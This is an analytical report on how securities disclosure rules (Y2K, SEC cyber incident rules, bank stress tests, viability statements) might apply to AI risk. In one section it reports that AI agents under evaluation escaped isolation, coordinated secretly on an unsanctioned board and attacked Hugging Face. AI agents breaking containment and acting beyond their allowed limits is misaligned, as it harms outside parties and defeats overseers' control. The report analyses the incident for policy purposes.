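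Staff then read 1,023 of the 1998 reports. They found no timetable in 64%, no estimate of future costs in 78% and a detailed plan in only 9%. About 67% stated that the problem was not material, but only 27% reported that the company had finished assessing it. So at least 40% of the reports must have called the problem immaterial without reporting a finished assessment. In guidance issued that January, staff had told companies to treat the problem as material until they had finished assessing it.

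After the July release, the SEC's chairman wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies to draw their attention to it. The SEC's *Third Report* on Year 2000 readiness (1999) compared what 349 companies disclosed before and after the release.

| Topic | Annual report for 1997 | Quarterly report to September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0% | 68% |
| Contingency plans | 0% | 59% |
| Completion dates for stages of the repairs | 6% | 74% |
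| Exposure to other companies' failures | 32% | 87% |
| Estimated future costs | 19% | 60% |
| Past costs in figures | 7% | 41% |

Worst-case disclosures went from absent to common within a few months of a release that specifically required them. Companies would have disclosed more by the autumn anyway, because the date was closer and they knew more about their systems, but that is unlikely to explain this change. Five years after the Task Force made its voluntary recommendations, only about one large company in ten disclosed its resilience in climate scenarios. Specific instructions from a regulator with enforcement powers seem to work much faster.

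The figures overstate compliance because the 349 companies surveyed had all written something about the problem. In December 1998 staff sent letters to 973 companies whose reports did not mention it. The survey also focused more on whether a company covered a topic than on how well. Staff still wanted companies to explain their worst cases better.

Almost 98% of the 11,290 investment fund filings that SEC staff surveyed mentioned the problem, but the typical fund disclosed little of use. It acknowledged the problem, said that it would be resolved and added that it could not guarantee success. Funds depended on outside firms to keep their records and process their trades, and usually just repeated those firms' assurances. The SEC got better information from a standard form that it required investment advisers to complete. It also proposed making brokers stop doing business if they were not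 ready by 15 October 1999, which gave them a much stronger reason to finish repairs than disclosure could.

### How investors responded

The evidence on share prices is mixed. *Y2K: Myth or Reality?* (Garcia-Feijoo and Wingender, 2007) is an event study, which compares price movements around an announcement with how prices would normally have moved. It found no significant abnormal return on the day across all announcements about the problem. Shares rose by 0.76% when a company announced that it had won a related contract, but fell by 0.36% when a company announced that it was ready. Among the companies that were ready, those that had spent more had higher returns.

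Garcia-Feijoo and Wingender concluded that investors understood how serious the problem was and which companies it affected. But they also found that companies that had announced they were ready had better profits and share returns after 2000 than others in their industries. If investors had fully understood what readiness implied about a company, they should have raised its share price when it made the announcement. Readiness may have been a sign of good management that investors missed.

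An event study of banks, *Y2K: Is There a lesson In the Bug That Did Not Bite?* (2008), found that share prices did not rise when banks announced that they had solved the problem. It also found some evidence, from a small sample, that investors worried about banks that were struggling with repairs. Investors may have assumed that most banks would be ready and reacted only to bad news. If so, the most useful disclosures were reports of trouble, which companies had the most reason to avoid making.

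Accounting researchers studied Year 2000 spending, one of the items that the SEC's release covered. *The new productivity paradox*, by Anderson, Banker and Ravindran, found that among large American companies in March 1999, each dollar of this spending was associated with about $60 of additional company value. Repairs alone could hardly be worth that much, but many companies had also replaced a collection of old systems with a single modern one, which may explain part of the figure. March 1999 also fell during the dot-com boom, when investors were enthusiastic about almost any spending on technology. Other research on whether investors value planned technology spending had produced mixed results, according to *The Valuation Implications of Future Investments in Information Technology* (2008).

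None of these studies tested whether the worst-case scenarios affected prices. They also do not show that disclosure made companies repair their systems sooner, since companies already had strong reasons to finish before 2000.

### Judging a warning when little goes wrong

January 2000 brought few serious failures. *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology* recounts that critics then said the danger had been exaggerated and companies had spent too much. *Y2K Tsunami?*, a database professor's look back, recalls that some authors profited from predicting disaster. Others argue that little went wrong because the repairs worked.

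A quiet January does little to settle the argument. Suppose that someone in 1998 thought the problem was equally likely to be serious or minor, with these chances of a major disruption:

| | Without repairs | With repairs |
|---|---|---|
| If the problem is serious | 50% | 5% |
| If the problem is minor | 5% | 1% |

If companies make the repairs and nothing happens, the chance that the problem was serious falls only from 50% to 49%:

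0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 0.49

If nobody makes repairs and still nothing happens, it falls to 34%. The best evidence therefore comes from places that did less. In 1999, SEC staff had heard that some countries were behind on repairs and thought some disruption was likely. Those countries also avoided major breakdowns, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But they may have relied less on old computers, caught up late or used repairs that others had already developed.

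Before the date, the SEC found about 25 problem areas, all of minimal risk, in the millions of lines of code that ran its own filing system. An industry-wide test in March and April 1999 produced only four errors in more than 250,000 results. Most of the repairs had been made by then, so the test can't show how many errors there would have been without them. The fault was clearly real, but its likely cost without repairs remains uncertain.

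Under the SEC's 1989 guidance, executives' judgment about a disclosure has to be objectively reasonable at the time they make it, regardless of what happens later. This is also the fairest way to assess an AI warning. If a developer reports dangerous behaviour in a test, fixes it and has no accident, the useful evidence is the test result and whether the behaviour returned when others repeated the test.

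### Why advanced AI is harder to disclose

Every company faced the same Year 2000 deadline, 17 months after the release, and could report its progress each quarter. AI accidents have no known date, and many AI risks are much further away. The SEC's success in getting companies to describe a loss less than two years ahead is therefore weak evidence that they would describe one ten years ahead equally well.

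The fault was also known, so programmers could search for two-digit years, or set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. Developers can test current AI models for dangerous behaviour, but they can't test a model they have not yet built.

Companies knew how to repair the Year 2000 fault, so their figures for progress and remaining cost helped investors judge how much work was left. If a company had fixed and tested 80% of its systems, investors could tell roughly how much remained. Nobody can calculate a similar percentage for preventing loss of control of AI, because researchers do not agree on what would prevent it.

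A company that failed to repair its systems before 2000 would have borne much of the loss itself, so its shareholders had good reason to want the work done, even though some failures would also have harmed others. If a frontier developer loses control of a model, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company. A company that only depends on AI is closer to the position of companies in 1998. It can't know when its supplier might withdraw a model, but it can switch the model off for a day, see which operations stop, and tell investors what a longer outage would cost.

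## Cyber attacks: reporting incidents and oversight

Cyber attacks, like AI accidents, have no date that a company can prepare for. The SEC published guidance in 2011 and 2018 on how its existing rules applied to them. But the SEC (2023) found that companies still disclosed too little, in varying detail and sometimes mixed in with unrelated risks. It therefore adopted two binding rules:

- **Event reports.** A company must file an event report within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material (Item 1.05 of Form 8-K). The report covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or likely impact.
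- **Annual reports.** A company must describe how it manages cyber risks, if it has a process for doing so, and whether those risks are reasonably likely to affect it materially. It must also explain how the board oversees them and what managers do (Item 106 of Regulation S-K).

The SEC had also proposed that companies disclose which directors had cyber expertise, but it dropped this after public comments.

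### From detection to filing

A company has to detect an incident before it can report it, so one that monitors its systems badly may have little to report. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information systems or the information on them. A weakness that nobody has exploited does not count.

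Next, the company has to decide whether the incident is material, using the same test as in *Basic*. The four days run from that decision, not from the attack or its discovery. SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures* notes that companies must decide without undue delay, but the rule doesn't set a number of days. If a company discovers a theft on a Monday and decides exactly three weeks later that it is material, the report is due that Friday, 25 days after the discovery.

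The company can then ask for a delay, which the U.S. Attorney General can grant only if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary national security cases, by a further 60. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T filed its disclosure in July, 12 weeks after first hearing of the theft.

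If the company does not yet know how much damage the attack did when it files, it must state what is missing and amend the report within four business days of finding out, according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023). A company does not lose its right to use Form S-3, a short form for selling new shares quickly, by reporting late, so companies have somewhat less reason to rush a decision they are unsure about.

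### What companies reported

The rule on event reports took effect for most companies in December 2023. By late 2024 the law firm Paul Hastings had counted 75 disclosures of cyber incidents by 48 companies. Fewer than one in ten described a material impact.

Some companies filed under the item for material incidents while reporting no material effect. Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise did so in January 2024, perhaps because filing seemed safer than staying silent. In May, the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events. He warned that investors might otherwise mistake an immaterial attack for a material one.

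Investors may learn of a cyber attack quickly but not how large the loss will be, because a company may know little in the first four days. In February 2024 UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, reported an attack on its payments subsidiary, Change Healthcare, the day after discovering it. At that point the company had not determined that the attack was likely to materially affect its finances. The attack cost it about $3 billion that year.

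The annual statements cover oversight, so they could in principle influence boards directly. But a company can comply by naming the responsible committee and describing how often managers brief it, and investors cannot judge from those facts whether the company is well protected.

Experience with the 2011 guidance gives another reason to expect boilerplate. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found that companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. That link weakened after the guidance because companies began to disclose cyber risks regardless of their exposure, so investors learned less from each disclosure.

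### How share prices moved

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery when the company had disclosed the attack, and by about 3.6% when it had not.

For a company worth $10 billion, those falls are $70 million and $360 million. Managers probably withheld the worst attacks, so the difference probably reflects the severity of the attacks as well as any penalty for secrecy. This suggests that voluntary disclosure fails where investors need it most, which supports a mandate. The study predates the 2023 rules, so it doesn't measure their effect.

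### SolarWinds and vague warnings

SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in its updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020, and its shares fell by about 25% in two days.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security in October 2023. It alleged that the company's risk factors had described attacks in generic, hypothetical terms, even though an internal presentation in 2018 had warned that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable. The SEC also alleged that the company's website described its password and access controls as strong when employees knew they were poor.

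In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claim about risk factors. He found that the risk factors had described the danger starkly enough and that more detail could have helped attackers. He let the fraud claim over the website statement proceed because it concerned the company's existing practices. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

Companies can still be penalized for vague warnings if the event has already happened. In October 2024, four companies breached by the same hackers paid the SEC a total of about $7 million to settle charges over their disclosures. Unisys, a technology company, paid the largest penalty, $4 million, for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions.

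A frontier developer that warns in general terms that its models "could" escape control would therefore face fairly little legal risk until one does. Repeating that warning after its agents had broken out of a test could mislead investors. SolarWinds also faced less legal trouble over its vague warnings than over its specific assurances, which gives lawyers another reason to keep AI disclosures general.

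### Pressure to repeal the rules

On 10 April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind both cyber rules, or at least to narrow them and add a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, according to freewritings.law. They object that no other risk has its own disclosure item. According to ICBA (2026), one of the five, they also argue that disclosing details of a company's defences can help attackers.

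An earlier petition, SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident*, argued that public reports conflict with confidential ones and that the provision for delays is too complex and narrow. Criminals have also tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023, before it took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had not disclosed the attack.

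The objection about attackers is reasonable, but the SEC had already narrowed the rule to meet it. The original proposal would have required companies to publish whether they had fixed the problem, but the final rule dropped that and requires them to describe the impact of the attack. Pape (2026) pointed out in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that the same groups want Congress to keep a law under which companies share information about threats in confidence. If the rule were scrapped and the law kept, regulators would still learn of a serious attack on a bank, but its investors might not.

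Both rules appear to have survived so far. A&O Shearman listed the SEC's main proposals on 23 November 2026, and none concerned the cyber rules, though the agency is reviewing Regulation S-K line by line. One proposal would exempt about 81% of reporting companies from some requirements, but the exemptions the firm lists concern audits and executive pay.

### A similar rule for AI incidents

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose applying the cyber model to AI. The SEC would first publish guidance on which AI events are material. It would then add an item for AI incidents to the event report. The annual report would gain a permanent section on AI strategy, governance, risks and dependence on suppliers.

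The trigger for filing would be an effect on the company, not a change in technology. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), a post from the same project, gives examples such as a model that misprices loans, an outage, or the sudden loss of another company's model. A company could also review whether to file when a measure it already tracks, such as the rate at which users defeat a model's safeguards, moves far outside its normal range.

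The project collected 7,856 event reports that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned business deals or financial results, and few discussed safety. Companies often used the voluntary Item 8.01, which suggests that they were unsure where to report AI events.

The data support the proposal only in part. The researchers had sorted the reports by filing item and had not yet analysed the full text, so they could have missed safety incidents within other items. They also stressed that large technology companies filed little:

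| Company | AI-related event reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 14 |
| Meta | 12 |
| Nvidia | 11 |
| Microsoft | 10 |
| Alphabet | 9 |

Together the five companies filed 56 reports, or 0.7% of the total. That is an average of 11 each, compared with 4.5 for all companies in the data. Their size therefore explains their silence on safety better than a low rate of reporting does. A $50 million AI failure could ruin a small lender, but Microsoft could call it immaterial.

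Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm and found that the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of them in their filings. Many of these harms fell on outsiders and cost the company little. A new disclosure item would not lead companies to report such harms if it covered only what was material to their own investors.

The proposal also assumes that the cyber rules worked. The post claims that companies now disclose attacks much faster and more comparably, and seem to devote more resources to security, but it gives no figures. The proposal's first step is modeled on the 2011 cyber guidance, which made risk disclosures less informative. AI guidance could have the same effect. An SEC advisory committee voted for such guidance in December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial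 Intelligence* (2025). The proposal's event report is more promising because it covers something that has happened, which is harder to describe in boilerplate.

Any such rule would not cover private developers. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) proposes requiring companies that raise large sums privately to meet public disclosure standards. For example, it would count each investor in a pooled investment vehicle separately, so that a developer would reach the legal limit on the number of shareholders sooner.

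### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

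OpenAI was not a listed company, so it had no duty to file an event report. If Hugging Face had been listed, the attack would clearly have been a cyber incident for it, and it would have had to file if it judged the attack material. It is less clear whether a listed OpenAI would have had to file, because the rule covers incidents that jeopardise the company's own systems or information, and most of the damage was to someone else's. The stronger view is that the rule would have applied, because agents that break out of isolation and coordinate in secret also compromise the systems meant to contain them.

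Materiality is less clear. Suppose the direct cost was $1 billion, or about 0.1% of the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in March. If the attack also created a 5% chance of new restrictions that would cut the company's value by a fifth, the expected loss from those restrictions would be about $8.5 billion, or 1%. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). A reasonable investor would probably have wanted to know that the company's agents had attacked another business and that the company had paused some training as a result.

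The deadline would have depended on when OpenAI decided that the incident was material:

| Date of the decision | What happened that day | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers | Friday 24 July |
| Tuesday 18 August | OpenAI announced the training pause | Monday 24 August |
| Wednesday 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | Tuesday 1 September |

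The first date is the easiest to defend, because OpenAI knew by then who was responsible and how serious the failure was. Waiting until late August would have been hard to reconcile with the duty to decide promptly.

The AI item that Strauss and colleagues propose would apply regardless of whose systems were at risk, as long as the incident had a material effect on OpenAI's operations. The training pause might count as one. Yet Strauss and O'Reilly argue that a runaway superintelligence does not belong in corporate filings, and that market competition, "not rogue models", drives the risks that companies should disclose. The July attack weakens that distinction because the agents, though far from superintelligent, acted outside their limits and caused a business problem that investors would care about.

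### When the first serious event is the catastrophe

Incident reports help investors if small failures come before large ones. Suppose that for every AI catastrophe there are, on average, four lesser accidents that are material and 95 near misses that are not. If these events are independent and come in random order, there is a 20% chance that the first material event is the catastrophe. If companies had to report only material events, investors would then get no warning. If companies also had to report near misses, the chance of no warning would fall to 1%.

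These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that near misses reveal the same weakness that would cause the disaster, but a more capable model might fail in a way that no earlier model could. Even so, the example shows how much warning investors can miss when companies disclose only material incidents. The SEC's original cyber proposal would have made companies consider whether individually immaterial incidents were material in total. The final rule requires this only for related incidents.

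American mining law has a different trigger for disclosure. Since 2010, a listed mine operator has had to file an event report when a federal inspector orders workers out because of imminent danger, even if nobody is hurt and the order isn't material to investors. Operators must also include their safety records in their regular financial reports, though, as with the British emissions rule, the records were already public elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues (2017) found in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* that safety violations and injuries both fell by more than 10% relative to mines outside the rule.

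An AI version of mine safety reporting could require a report whenever a system leaves its test environment or acts against an explicit restriction, whatever the incident cost. Federal inspectors decide when a danger in a mine is imminent, but an AI developer would often be judging itself. It might also look less hard for failures that it would have to publish. Investors could not learn from a near-miss report whether the company would survive a much worse accident. The company would have to analyze that hypothetical loss separately.

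## Bank stress tests and viability statements: who chooses the scenario and the horizon

In a bank stress test, a supervisor describes a hypothetical severe recession, large banks each estimate their losses in it, and the supervisor usually publishes the results for each bank. British listed companies make a looser assessment in their viability statements, where the board says whether it expects the company to survive over a period that the board chooses.

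### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not trust the accounts of large American banks. Lehman Brothers had failed the previous September, and outsiders could not tell how many of the other banks' loans would go bad. In February, supervisors led by the Federal Reserve began testing the 19 largest US banking groups at the same time. These groups held about two thirds of the banking system's assets.

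The supervisors wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. The first followed economists' consensus forecast. In the second, "more adverse" scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and did not grow in 2010, house prices fell by another 22%, and unemployment rose to 8.9%. The test then had four steps:

1. The supervisors gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan. In the adverse scenario, a bank would lose 18% to 20% of its credit card lending over two years, and 7% to 8.5% of its ordinary mortgages.
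2. Each bank estimated its losses and the income it could set against them. It could use other loss rates if it had evidence for them.
3. The supervisors compared the banks' answers, asked for more data and made their own final estimates.
4. They calculated how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer. Common equity, the most dependable kind, had to equal at least 4% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

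Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $5 billion of common equity. Ignoring tax, it loses $8 billion and earns $5 billion in the scenario, which leaves it with $2 billion of common equity. It needs $4 billion, so it is $2 billion short.

Supervisors normally keep their findings about a bank confidential, but this time they published them, hoping to reduce uncertainty. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put the 19 groups' losses in the adverse scenario at about $600 billion. Their loans would lose 9.1% of their value in two years, a higher rate than American banks suffered in the early 1930s. Ten groups had a combined capital shortfall of $185 billion at the end of 2008. Asset sales, exchanges of one kind of share for another and better profits had since reduced it to $75 billion.

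| Billions of dollars | Losses in the scenario | Income and reserves to absorb them | Shortfall at end of 2008 | Shortfall in May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 136.6 | 74.5 | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Citigroup | 104.7 | 49.0 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 97.4 | 72.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wells Fargo | 86.1 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| All 19 groups | 599.2 | 362.9 | 185.0 | 74.6 |

Under the stress scenario, JPMorgan Chase would have lost almost as much as Citigroup, but it had $87 billion of common equity, compared with Citigroup's $23 billion. A list of risk factors would probably have been much the same for both banks.

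Each bank with a shortfall had 30 days to write a plan and about six months to carry it out. The US Treasury offered to invest in any bank that could not raise the money privately. By November, common equity at the ten banks had risen by more than $77 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009).

The Fed called its 2009 stress test deliberately stringent. But unemployment averaged 9.3% that year, higher than in the test's adverse scenario, though output and house prices fell less than the scenario assumed. Even experts who are describing a familiar kind of crisis only one year ahead can underestimate part of it.

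### What the results did to prices

*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) examines how the shares of the 18 listed groups moved around four announcements about the test. The largest movement came in late February, more than two months before the results. Over three days, shares in the banks that later proved short of capital had an average abnormal return of about 25%, compared with about 2% for the other banks.

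In those three days, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke indicated that the government would not use the results to nationalise banks, and the Treasury explained the terms on which it would invest. That news mattered mainly to weak banks, so investors must already have had a good idea of which banks were weak.

When the results came out in May, shares in the banks with shortfalls rose again, by about 13%, compared with 3% for the rest. They rose because analysts had expected a larger total shortfall, of $100 billion to $200 billion. After allowing for what investors had expected of each bank, Peristiani and colleagues found that larger shortfalls went with lower returns. Investors had known which banks would have shortfalls but not how large they would be. The journal version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), reached the same conclusion.

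That conclusion depends heavily on using each bank's February price movement as a proxy for investors' expectations, which the researchers could not measure directly. Without this proxy, the size of the shortfall explains almost none of the differences in May returns. Eighteen banks is also a small sample. Since prices moved more in February than in May, the promise of support probably did at least as much as the figures to calm investors.

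After 2009 the Fed made its stress tests annual, so later research had more dates to study. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, examined nine announcements up to 2015. They noticed that an ordinary event study can miss news. If one bank's shares rise by 3% and another's fall by 3%, the average is zero, even though investors have learned something about both. They therefore measured the size of each movement, regardless of direction.

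By that measure, the tested banks' shares moved by an average of 2.75% over three days. The movement was larger than normal around all nine announcements, and significantly so around seven. Shares in riskier banks and in banks with more debt moved more. Shares in large banks outside the test also moved, by 2.38%, so a large part of the news concerned banking in general. The price of insurance against a bank's default changed little after 2009, perhaps because lenders thought the scenarios very unlikely.

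Some of this movement may have reflected news about dividends rather than losses, because from 2011 the Fed could stop a bank from paying dividends if it did badly in the test. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) separated the two kinds of news by comparing the reactions of different assets. They found that investors also valued the results as a sign of how resilient banks were.

This is better evidence that scenario results can move prices than anything in the research on climate disclosure, where no study isolated the effect of the scenarios. But the projected losses were at most two or three years away, and supervisors had checked them against confidential data and could make a bank raise capital. Investors would have much less reason to believe the results if an AI developer chose its own scenario and assessed itself.

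### The advantages and dangers of a common scenario

All the banks faced the same recession, so investors could compare them more easily than companies that choose their own climate scenarios. If one bank had assumed a 5% fall in house prices and reported a loss of $2 billion, while another assumed 20% and reported $6 billion, investors could not have told which was riskier. Testing every bank at once also let supervisors challenge an implausibly low loss estimate by comparing it with those of similar banks.

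The drawback of a shared scenario, as with standard climate scenarios, is that every firm can miss the same risk. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. It had grown too recently to have taken the Fed's stress test, but a pass would have been weak evidence that it could withstand rising rates, because the main scenarios of 2022 and 2023 assumed low or falling rates.

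The 2026 scenario was again a recession in which interest rates fell. Over two years, unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39% (Federal Reserve, February 2026). All 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital despite more than $708 billion of projected loan losses (Federal Reserve, June 2026).

Banks may also prepare for the test and neglect other dangers. If the Fed's model assumes that every mortgage in a category loses 8% of its value, a bank that knows this can replace its safest mortgages in that category with riskier ones that pay more interest, without changing its test result. Flannery and colleagues found no sign that banks had shifted between types of loan in response to the test. But their data could not reveal changes within a type, where a bank could most easily hide extra risk. They also studied fairly calm years, when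 few banks failed the test.

The temptation may grow now that the Fed will ask for public comments on its scenarios and models every year. Its board approved this by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had argued that comments would help it correct faults in the models. Michael Barr, who dissented, said the changes would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, on the Brazilian news site TNOnline.

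The reform makes the test harder to prepare for, because banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. It also makes capital requirements respond more slowly to new results, because from 2028 the Fed will set them using the average of each bank's last two results. If the projected fall in a bank's capital grows from 3 percentage points one year to 5 the next, the Fed will use 4.

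Any published AI scenario would create the same temptation. A company that knew the test covered the loss of one named supplier could sign a contract with a second supplier and examine no other risks.

### Stretching the horizon to 30 years

A recession does most of its damage to banks within two or three years, so a short stress test suits it. *Right Direction, Wrong Equipment* (Thomä and Dupre, 2017) showed how little a slower risk registers in such a test. The paper examined what a rapid move away from fossil fuels would add to the European bank stress test for 2016 to 2018.

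Thomä and Dupre calculated that climate risk would add almost nothing to the European stress test over three years. Even if share prices fell by 75% at the companies responsible for about 80% of emissions, the whole stock market would fall by 13% to 15%, and the test already assumed a fall of at least 16%. Their calculation leaves out knock-on effects, and a bank that lent mainly to oil companies would suffer far more than the average. They recommended that supervisors monitor slow, disruptive risks separately, giving energy and automation as examples.

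In June 2021 the Bank of England tried a much longer horizon, giving Britain's largest banks and insurers three 30-year climate scenarios. Governments acted at once in the first, waited until 2031 and then acted abruptly in the second, and took no further action in the third. Most of the damage in the third would in reality come after 2050, so the Bank brought it forward to fit within the 30 years. The firms had to assume they would keep the same loans and investments throughout.

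The Bank published the results in May 2022. Climate losses would reduce the firms' yearly profits by about 10% to 15% on average, which they could probably bear. Early action would cost least. The Bank stressed that these estimates were very uncertain. Many firms lacked data on their customers and relied on models bought from others.

Averaging a loss over 30 years can make it look less severe than it is. A 10% to 15% reduction in annual profit over that period adds up to 3 to 4.5 years of profit. A bank could cope with that loss if it were spread evenly, but might not survive if most of it came in one year.

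The Bank of England published only industry totals, not individual firms' results. It had designed the exercise to explore the risks and improve firms' methods, not to set capital requirements. The methods were also so new that differences between two banks' figures might have reflected their models more than their lending. Withholding individual results was reasonable, but investors learned nothing about any particular bank. The exercise could influence boards and supervisors, but it could hardly change one bank's share price relative to another's.

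### Letting the board choose: viability statements

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which writes Britain's corporate governance code, introduced the viability statement in 2014. The board must say whether it reasonably expects the company to stay in business and pay its debts over a future period that the board chooses. It must also explain how it reached that view and why it chose that period, which the FRC expects to be much longer than a year. As with the rest of the code, a company may depart from this rule if it explains why.

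The FRC found that most boards chose three years, usually because the company's business plan covered that period. Some chose five. Companies rarely looked much further, even when their factories or debts would last for decades. The FRC encouraged boards to discuss the company's long-term prospects first and then make the narrower viability statement.

It also found the descriptions of stress tests weak. Many companies said they had tested severe but plausible scenarios, but they did not disclose the assumptions or the results. Readers could not tell whether "severe" meant a 5% or a 50% fall in sales.

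The statement's wording makes it a poor guide to unlikely disasters. A company with a 2% yearly chance of a ruinous AI accident would have about an 82% chance of avoiding one for ten years, so its board could honestly say it expected the company to survive. The statement is also an unreliable guide to ordinary trouble. In March 2017 the construction company Carillion published a three-year viability statement, then collapsed ten months later.

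In 2021 the British government proposed replacing the viability statement with a resilience statement, which would have made large companies assess their resilience over at least five years. After consulting companies, it dropped the fixed period. The revised plan still included a reverse stress test, which works backwards from a company's failure, a method the British actuaries suggested for climate change. The government withdrew the plan in October 2023, and the FRC kept the viability statement when it revised the code three months later.

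### Proposals for an AI stress test

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be better prepared for a market shock caused by AI. The main American and European exercises that year covered other risks, with the Fed testing for a recession and the European Central Bank for geopolitical conflict.

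The European exercise is a reverse stress test, a design that could suit AI. The supervisor sets the damage, a fall of at least 3 percentage points in a bank's main capital ratio, and each bank identifies the geopolitical events that would cause it. The supervisor does not have to guess which event is most dangerous for each bank, and a bank cannot make the test easier by choosing a mild one. The results show investors where each bank is vulnerable, but they do not show which bank would lose most.

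The Fed's test also requires banks with large trading or custody businesses to assume that their largest trading partner suddenly defaults. A supervisor could similarly tell every bank to assume that it loses its most important AI supplier overnight. This common instruction would require each bank to examine its own greatest vulnerability.

Estimating the losses would be harder, because supervisors have no record of AI failures comparable to the decades of bad loans they used to set loss rates in 2009. So AI tests would probably have to resemble the Bank of England's climate exercise, with results for the industry as a whole and no effect on capital requirements, until firms' estimates became reliable enough to compare.

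## What listed companies now say about AI risk

Investors will learn about AI risk mainly from the risk factors in annual reports unless supervisors introduce AI stress tests. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), from a law firm that represents shareholders, notes that the SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI. Each company therefore decides which AI risks are material to it under Item 105, the general rule on risk factors.

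### How many companies mention AI

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. They looked for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "AGI" and found about 110,000 matches. Of the 385 matches they checked by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI.

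The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024, about seven times the share for 2022. More companies now mention AI as a risk than as part of their business, and 26% mention it only as a risk. Some of these may be copying other companies' warnings, but AI can also threaten a company that doesn't use it. Of 20 such companies' reports that the researchers read closely, 12 contained warnings about cyber attacks or similar misuse of AI.

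The share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) by the Conference Board, a business research group. Vien (2025) gives 58% for 2024. In April 2026 the Conference Board put the 2025 figure at 83%, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

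| Companies | Annual reports | Proportion that name AI as a risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 of all sizes | For 2024, filed by 1 April 2025 | 43% | Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues |
| S&P 500 | Available by 15 August 2025 | 72% | The Conference Board |
| S&P 500 | 2025 | 83% | PR Newswire |
| Fortune 100 | As of August 2025 | 85% | The Pomerantz Monitor |

Company size explains much of the difference between the figures. The 7,000 include small companies and investment funds, which have less reason to discuss AI than a bank or a software company. The sources also label years differently. Most reports for 2024 came out in early 2025, so the 43% is comparable with the Conference Board's 72% for 2025, not its 58% for 2024. The 72% leaves out reports published after mid-August, which probably explains some of the later rise to 83%. The Conference Board also defines AI broadly,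 as Vien points out.

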